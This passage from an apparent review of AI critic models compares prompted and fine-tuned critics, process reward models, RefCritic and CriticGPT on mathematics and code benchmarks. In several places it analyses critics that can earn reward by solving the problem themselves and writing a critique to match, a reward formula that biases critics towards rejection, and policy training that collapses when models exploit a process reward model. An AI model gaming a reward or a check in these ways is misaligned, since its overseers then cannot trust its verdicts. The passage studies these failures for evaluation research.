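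- In cross-critique, every model reviews the same 2,093 solutions written by other models. Half of them are wrong, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%.
- In self-critique, each model reviews its own solutions.
- In iterative critique, the researchers repeatedly ask the critic whether it is sure, and it must analyse the solution again.

The table compares the reasoning model o1-mini with five conventional models, averaged over the eight sets:

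| Model | Solving directly (%) | After self-critique (%) | After cross-critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

o1-mini was the only model that improved its own answers on average, but this is weak evidence that it is good at self-critique. Its largest gains came from two sets on which its first answers were strangely poor. It solved 20.1% of the college mathematics problems, where every other model solved at least 40%, and 68.1% of ARC-Challenge, where the others solved at least 86%. It may have presented its first answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. On the other six sets, self-critique lowered its score by an average of 2.9 points.

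Cross-critique is a fairer comparison because all the models review the same solutions. o1-mini led by 4.6 points in this setting. In the iterative setting, it kept its advantage over repeated rounds, while Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-Math got steadily worse. Four of the five conventional models scored lower after cross-critique than when they solved the same questions from scratch, even though half of the solutions they reviewed were correct.

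The main objection to this method is that a strong model can ignore the solution, solve the problem itself and write a critique to match. To catch this, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B check for critics that solved the problem before criticising the solution, or that avoided the error they had pointed out. Experts who read a sample of 100 critiques found that 98% followed the required format, so the researchers left the Qwen check out of the scoring.

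A critique that follows the format may still have no effect on the correction. o1-mini also reasons at length before it writes its visible response, so checking that response can't show whether it had already solved the problem.

The scores do show that correcting a solution takes more than the ability to solve the problem. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 86.9% directly and o1-mini 81.3%, but after cross-critique o1-mini scored 85.1% and Qwen2.5-Math only 73.1%. However, o1-mini may have done better because it was more likely to disregard a bad solution.

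It is more informative to give the critique to a different model. *CriticEval* did this for mathematics and code with two models, Llama-2-70B-chat and InternLM2-20B:

| Source of feedback | Llama's corrections (% correct) | InternLM2's corrections (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 5.33 | 7.15 |
| InternLM2-20B | 12.47 | 10.33 |
| Human-annotated | 42.34 | 50.50 |

Llama corrected more than twice as many answers with InternLM2's feedback as with its own. The same model made the corrections in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the feedback. GPT-4's ratings poorly predicted how much the feedback helped. It rated InternLM2's feedback 7.53, close to the 8 assigned to the human feedback, but the human feedback led to three to five times as many correct answers. Even this test doesn't show whether a critique explained the mistake or just supplied the right answer.

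## Fine-tuned critics compared with general models

Most of the critics described so far are general models that researchers simply prompted to judge an answer. Developers can also train a model for the job. There are three main methods, and many critics combine them:

| Method | What goes in | What training rewards | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Problems, answers, and critiques by a stronger model | Reproducing the critique word by word | A written critique with a verdict or rating |
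| Step labels | Solutions with a right-or-wrong label on each step | Giving a high probability to the right label | A score for each step, usually with no explanation |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems and answers, on which the model writes its own critiques | A correct verdict, a successful correction, or a critique that people prefer | A written critique, often after a long chain of thought |

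Comparing a trained critic with the model it started from shows what the training added. A comparison with a larger general model shows whether the developer could have used that model instead of training a critic.

### Imitating a stronger model's critiques

Auto-J, UltraCM and TigerScore are versions of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on critiques written by GPT-4. In this kind of training, the model receives a question and an answer and learns to predict each word of the critique.

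Lin and colleagues tested two fine-tuned critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, on Tsinghua CriticBench. Auto-J had an error-class F1 of 65.29 and UltraCM 61.11. The ordinary chat version of Llama 2 13B scored 42.87 when asked for an analysis, so critique training seems to have added about 20 points. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 59.88 and GPT-4 scored 86.04. Lin and colleagues concluded that critique training can make a 13-billion-parameter model outperform GPT-3.5.

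That conclusion depends on the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 51.44 when asked for an analysis but 69.94 when asked for just a verdict, which is higher than either trained critic's score. Both critics score below the 68.1 that flagging every answer as wrong would earn. Flagging 89% of the answers at random would match Auto-J's score, and flagging 75% at random would match UltraCM's. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from flagging more answers as wrong.

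The results on *CriticEval* are mixed:

| Critic | Correlation with human ratings | Written feedback (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | 36.05 | 4.21 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.79 | 4.12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 30.61 | 3.70 |
| UltraCM-13B | 21.51 | 4.12 |
| TigerScore-13B | 17.87 | 3.31 |

Of the three models trained on critiques, only Auto-J beats Llama-2-70B on both feedback quality and agreement with human ratings, and only slightly. *CriticEval* nonetheless concludes that such models significantly outperform even Llama-2-70B. UltraCM writes better feedback than Llama-2-13B, but its ratings agree less with people's. TigerScore is worse than Llama-2-13B on both measures. All three are well behind InternLM2-7B, a general model about half their size, which scores 49.09 for agreement and 5.20 for feedback.

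UltraCM's weak ratings are not due to its size. The project that produced UltraCM also released UltraRM-13B, a reward model that scores an answer without writing anything. UltraRM's scores correlate with human ratings at 52.33, slightly higher than GPT-3.5's 51.44.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested what models fail to learn by imitating critiques. (This is not the Tang who led *RealCritic*.) They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model critique mathematics solutions, and kept about 10,000 critiques that reached the right verdict. They then used these critiques to fine-tune two 14-billion-parameter models, the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B and the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning (here called R1-Qwen-14B).

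Each trained critic judged solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model that wrote the solutions then revised the ones that the critic rejected:

| | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts before training (%) | 51.8 | 71.5 |
| Accuracy of verdicts after training (%) | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Problems solved with no critique (%) | 14.4 | 49.2 |
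| Problems solved after an untrained critique (%) | 14.5 | 52.1 |
| Problems solved after a trained critique (%) | 15.0 | 51.4 |

Training improved the critics' verdicts but hardly made their critiques more useful for fixing mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that the trained critics often reached a correct verdict through flawed reasoning. The critics also tended to point out where a solution went wrong without explaining how to fix it.

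A critic might beat even the improved score of 80.6% by rejecting every solution. Qwen2.5-14B solves only 14.4% of these problems, so rejecting everything would score 85.6% if the test had the same mix of right and wrong solutions.

### Learning from step labels

A process reward model learns from solutions with a label on each step. For every step, it outputs a probability q that the step is right. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

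- Loss = −ln q if the step is right
- Loss = −ln(1 − q) if the step is wrong

The loss is 2.30 when the model gives a wrong step a 90% chance of being right, and 0.11 when it gives that step a 10% chance. Because the model generates no text, it can score a whole solution with very little compute.

Labels are the main expense in training a fine-tuned critic. PRM800K, an OpenAI data set, has about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that its annotators qualified by agreeing with more than 75% of a set of reference labels, so a substantial share of the labels could still be wrong.

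Math-Shepherd, another data set, estimates its labels without human annotators. A language model finishes each solution several times, starting after the step being labeled. The more often these completions reach the right answer, the better the step's label. In the razor problem, few completions from step 2 would reach 25 cents, because that step leaves out the free pack.

Zheng and colleagues see two problems with this method. The labels depend heavily on the model that finishes the solutions, so they may not apply well to solutions by other models. A solution can also reach the right answer despite a faulty step, especially on hard problems, and the method then tends to label that step as correct.

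To compare the two kinds of label, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, after removing any problems that also appear in ProcessBench. These are the balanced F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Critic | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
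| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (estimated labels) | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 19.9 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |

Training on human labels nearly tripled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained model comes within five points of Qwen2.5-72B, a general model ten times its size. It scores slightly higher than the larger model on MATH, the dataset its training problems came from.

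Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B started from a different base model, so its labels may not explain the whole 25-point gap. Skywork-PRM-7B is a closer comparison because it was built on Qwen2.5-Math, like the model trained on human labels. It scores higher than that model on GSM8K but less than half as high on the two olympiad-level sets. A process reward model that works well on grade-school problems may therefore perform poorly on harder ones.

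Automatic labels can work much better if developers filter them. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B combined the Math-Shepherd method with a second language model that judged each step, and kept the examples on which the two agreed. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting model learned from about 1.5 million automatic annotations and scores 73.5 on ProcessBench. That is 12 points above Qwen2.5-72B.

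Pala and colleagues came close to this with about 400,000 examples, most of them from PRM800K. Their model, PathFinder-PRM-7B, first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it conflicts with the question or earlier steps, then uses both predictions to score the step.

PathFinder scores 69.5 on ProcessBench. On PRMBench, which uses inserted errors, it scores 67.7, compared with 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 66.8 for GPT-4o and 68.8 for an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0. Separating the two types of error helped little, since a version that merged them scored 67.3. Predicting errors before scoring the step helped more, as a version that did both at once scored 64.9.

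### Process reward models in 2026

Several process reward models from 2026 aim to reduce the need for human labels. Pisano and Navigli generate exact labels from planning puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to target squares. A planning program finds the shortest solution, and every possible move gets one of five scores:

- 0 if the rules forbid it
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
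- 0.5 if the player will have to return to an earlier position
- 0.75 if it is a valid move but not the best one
- 1 if it belongs to an optimal plan

This method produced nearly a million labelled steps in 11 kinds of puzzle. Adding these steps to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved process reward models in mathematics and even more in other kinds of reasoning. However, the scores measure progress as well as correctness. A detour that breaks no rule loses a quarter of a point, but ProcessBench would not count it as an error.

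Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a small set of human step labels with many cheap labels that say only whether the final answer is right. For each step, their model, RSP, estimates the probability b that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then. It also estimates the probability r that the step repairs reasoning that already contained an error. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then:

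- New v = v × (1 − b) + (1 − v) × r

Suppose in the razor solution, r is 0.1 for every step, and b is 0.8 for step 2 and 0.05 for the others. Starting from 1, v falls to 0.95 after step 1 and 0.195 after step 2, then rises to 0.27 after step 3. RSP reports the first step at which v is below 0.5, which is step 2. The final value of v depends on all three steps, so even a single "wrong" label for the whole answer helps train the estimates for step 2.

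RSP, built on Qwen3-4B, scores 65.8 on ProcessBench. An ordinary process reward model trained on the step labels alone scores 56.6. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on a much larger set of step labels, scores 70.5 in the same tests.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a critic without labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure the probability that Qwen2.5-14B gives to each sign. A step scores highly as the location of the first error if the model gives high probability to a plus after every earlier step and to a minus after that step. They score several solutions together, because models tend to judge more reliably that way, and train another copy of the model to choose high-scoring locations.

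The resulting model, uPRM, averages 48.4 on ProcessBench, 11 points more than Qwen2.5-14B does when it scores each solution separately by the same method. But the same Qwen model does just as well without extra training if it can write out its critique, scoring 49.7 in Tang and colleagues' tests.

Gadetsky and colleagues concede that uPRM may trail the best supervised models at locating errors. They argue that this matters less than how well a process reward model can choose between answers or train other models. When ten process reward models each chose one of eight answers, their accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 60.8%, while perfect choices would have given 69.1%. Math-Shepherd's model, one of the weakest on ProcessBench, reached 60.4% and uPRM reached 60.1%.

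Gan and colleagues found much the same. A model trained only on final answers scored 37.6 on ProcessBench, far below RSP, but was nearly as good at picking the best answer (73.9%, compared with 74.4% for RSP). Picking the best answer requires telling good solutions from bad ones, but not locating the errors in the bad ones.

Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM as the only source of reward when training other models to solve problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed its training without learning to exploit the reward. Training with a supervised process reward model built on the same solutions collapsed within 50 iterations. A critic's high accuracy on a fixed benchmark doesn't show how reliable it will be when another model is trained to maximize its scores.

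### Rewarding the verdict and the correction

Critics learn to write like their teacher model from imitation and to score steps from step labels. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a critique for its results. Tang and colleagues used it to train RefCritic, starting from the two 14-billion-parameter models that had already learned by imitation.

They selected about 120,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, they kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution. The critic reads a solution, reasons about it, and returns a verdict and suggestions for fixing it. Its reward is:

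- Reward = J + λ × C

J is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. C counts only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong solution. The model that wrote the solution then revises it eight times using the critique, and C is the share of those revisions that reach the right answer. The weight λ was 0 for the first 600 training steps, to save the compute needed to generate revisions, and 1 for the next 300.

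Suppose RefCritic rejects the razor solution and six of the eight revisions reach 25 cents. With λ at 1, its reward is 1.75, which is 1 for the correct verdict plus 0.75 for the revisions. It would get 0 for accepting this solution and 1 for accepting a correct one.

This formula biases the critic towards rejection. If the critic assigns probability p to a solution being wrong, and estimates that half of the revisions will succeed, rejecting it earns 1.5p on average and accepting it earns 1 − p. Rejection is the better choice whenever p is above 40%.

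A critic can also earn the full reward by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in its critique. Tang and colleagues filtered the imitation data to remove critiques that risked giving away the solution, but the reward formula doesn't distinguish between explaining a mistake and supplying the answer.

After reinforcement learning, the critiques did lead to better corrections. On the 2025 AIME, one round of critique and revision raised accuracy from 14.4% to 21.2% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 49.1% to 56.3% for R1-Qwen-14B. Rewarding corrections accounts for only a small part of these gains. When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B only on verdicts in the second stage, it still reached 19.6%. On two other sets of competition problems, the reward for corrections added 1.3 and 2.1 points.

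The critiques also grew longer, from an average of about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the Qwen2.5 critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1-trained one. RefCritic's training therefore probably works partly as ordinary reasoning training does, by getting the model to think longer before it answers.

RefCritic never saw step labels, but Tang and colleagues also tested it on ProcessBench by having Qwen2.5-14B read each critique and extract the number of the faulty step:

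| Critic | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 49.7 |
| RefCritic-Qwen-14B | 68.0 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, prompted | 68.8 |
| RefCritic-R1-14B | 77.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, prompted | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 60.2 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 65.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 63.3 |
| SCRIT-72B | 50.0 |

The training added 18 points to the ordinary model and 8 to the reasoning model. The reasoning model's true gain may be less than 8 points, because *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reported 73.1 for the untrained R1-Qwen-14B. RefCritic-Qwen-14B beats the much larger Qwen2.5-72B by almost 8 points, but it is level with R1-Qwen-7B, a general reasoning model half its size that had no critic training.

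The bottom three rows are other trained critics, and they show that such training doesn't always help. ThinkPRM, a reasoning model fine-tuned by imitation, scores lower than either of the prompted reasoning models in the table. SCRIT-72B does well on GSM8K (80.2) but scores only 27.8 on OlympiadBench, where the prompted Qwen2.5-72B scores 52.8.

Tang and colleagues' further claim that RefCritic outperforms models trained on step labels is only partly true. Their table gives Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B a score of 56.5, but every figure in that row matches the scores that Zheng and colleagues published for a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 70.5 in Gan and colleagues' tests and 73.5 according to Pala and colleagues, which puts it ahead of RefCritic-Qwen-14B and behind RefCritic-R1-14B.

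RefCritic helps somewhat outside the conditions it was trained on. On programming problems, R1-Qwen-14B improved from 51.0% to 54.1% after revising its answers with RefCritic's help, compared with 52.4% after using its own critiques without critique training. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, generated 32 answers to each 2025 AIME problem, and discarding those that RefCritic-R1-14B rejected raised the accuracy of its majority vote by 1.5 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to less than half a problem.

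### CriticGPT and human preferences

RefCritic's rewards require problems whose answers a program can check. For other tasks, people can judge the critiques instead. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where they trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. The paper continued the work of Saunders and colleagues on critiques that assist human evaluators.

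CriticGPT takes a request and the code written for it, and returns comments attached to specific passages. To create its training data, human contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and described each one as if they had found it during a review. They then compared critiques of the same code, considering whether each one caught the known bug and whether it reported problems that didn't exist. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

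CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or human contractors paid to review the code. On code with natural errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

CriticGPT's main weakness is that it reports bugs that don't exist. The researchers could partly control this by generating many critiques and choosing among them based on the reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem mentioned. A larger bonus produced critiques that found more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

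CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT is good evidence that critic training helped, since both models belonged to the same broad generation. But CriticGPT had trained on inserted bugs, so a test with inserted bugs favoured it. General models have also become much better at this task. The six small general models in Farrag's study missed only 1% of the inserted bugs in short programs, so on such code a specialised critic could now improve on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

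### Harder problems and newer general models

Trained critics score much lower on frontier-level mathematics. Pandit and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had the best ProcessBench score of any process reward model they considered. The table compares it with three prompted models by balanced F1:

| Critic | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
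| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | 50.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |

The trained model's score fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 at locating the first error on Hard2Verify, but Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model of the same size and generation, fell even further. The trained model's lead over it grew from 17 points to 21, so the training still helped on the harder problems, though not enough to match a newer reasoning model with less than half as many parameters.

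Pandit and colleagues attribute the weakness of process reward models to learning scores that tend to reflect whether a step could lead to a correct short answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct. Hard2Verify counts a step without proper justification as wrong, even if it points towards the right conclusion.

Some smaller process reward models do better on part of the task. UniversalPRM-7B scores 60.3 when it labels every step, nearly the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 60.4. But it scores only 26.0 at locating the first error, compared with 39.3 for Claude.

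The value of critic training also depends on how well the starting model can already reason. Here are five trained critics beside the models they came from, with the ProcessBench scores that those models get when researchers only prompt them:

| Trained critic | Base model | Base model, prompted | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.9 | 56.5 | +36.6 |
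| RefCritic-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 49.7 | 68.0 | +18.3 |
| RefCritic-R1-14B | R1-Qwen-14B | 68.8 | 77.1 | +8.3 |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-14B | 49.7 | 48.4 | −1.3 |
| RSP | Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 65.8 | −14.5 |

Training helped most where the base model was a poor critic, and least where it already reasoned at length. RSP is the extreme case of a reasoning model that training didn't help. Turning Qwen3-4B into this process reward model seems to have made it worse at finding errors, because RSP has to score each step without reasoning first. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* measured Qwen3-4B's score of 80.3 in a separate experiment, possibly with a different version of the model. Qwen3-4B also scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained critic 18 times its size.

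The main reason to use a process reward model anyway is that it takes less compute. RSP produces all of its scores in one pass per solution, whereas RefCritic-R1-14B writes about 8,000 tokens for each critique. Developers who need to score millions of solutions may accept the lower accuracy, especially if they only need to choose the best of several answers.

In 2024 and early 2025, small trained critics clearly beat larger general models that didn't reason at length, on tests that resembled the critics' training data. Newer general models have since erased most of that advantage in mathematics. Developers can train these newer models as critics too, but few published comparisons include a current frontier model.

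*AdvancedMathBench* allows a rough comparison between a fine-tuned critic and general models. The error detection and acceptance rates of its trained critic, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, imply a balanced F1 of about 69 on a test of 94 proofs. On the benchmark's main set of proofs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower and GPT-5.5 scored higher. If the two sets are about equally hard, a 35-billion-parameter critic can beat some frontier models at checking advanced proofs.
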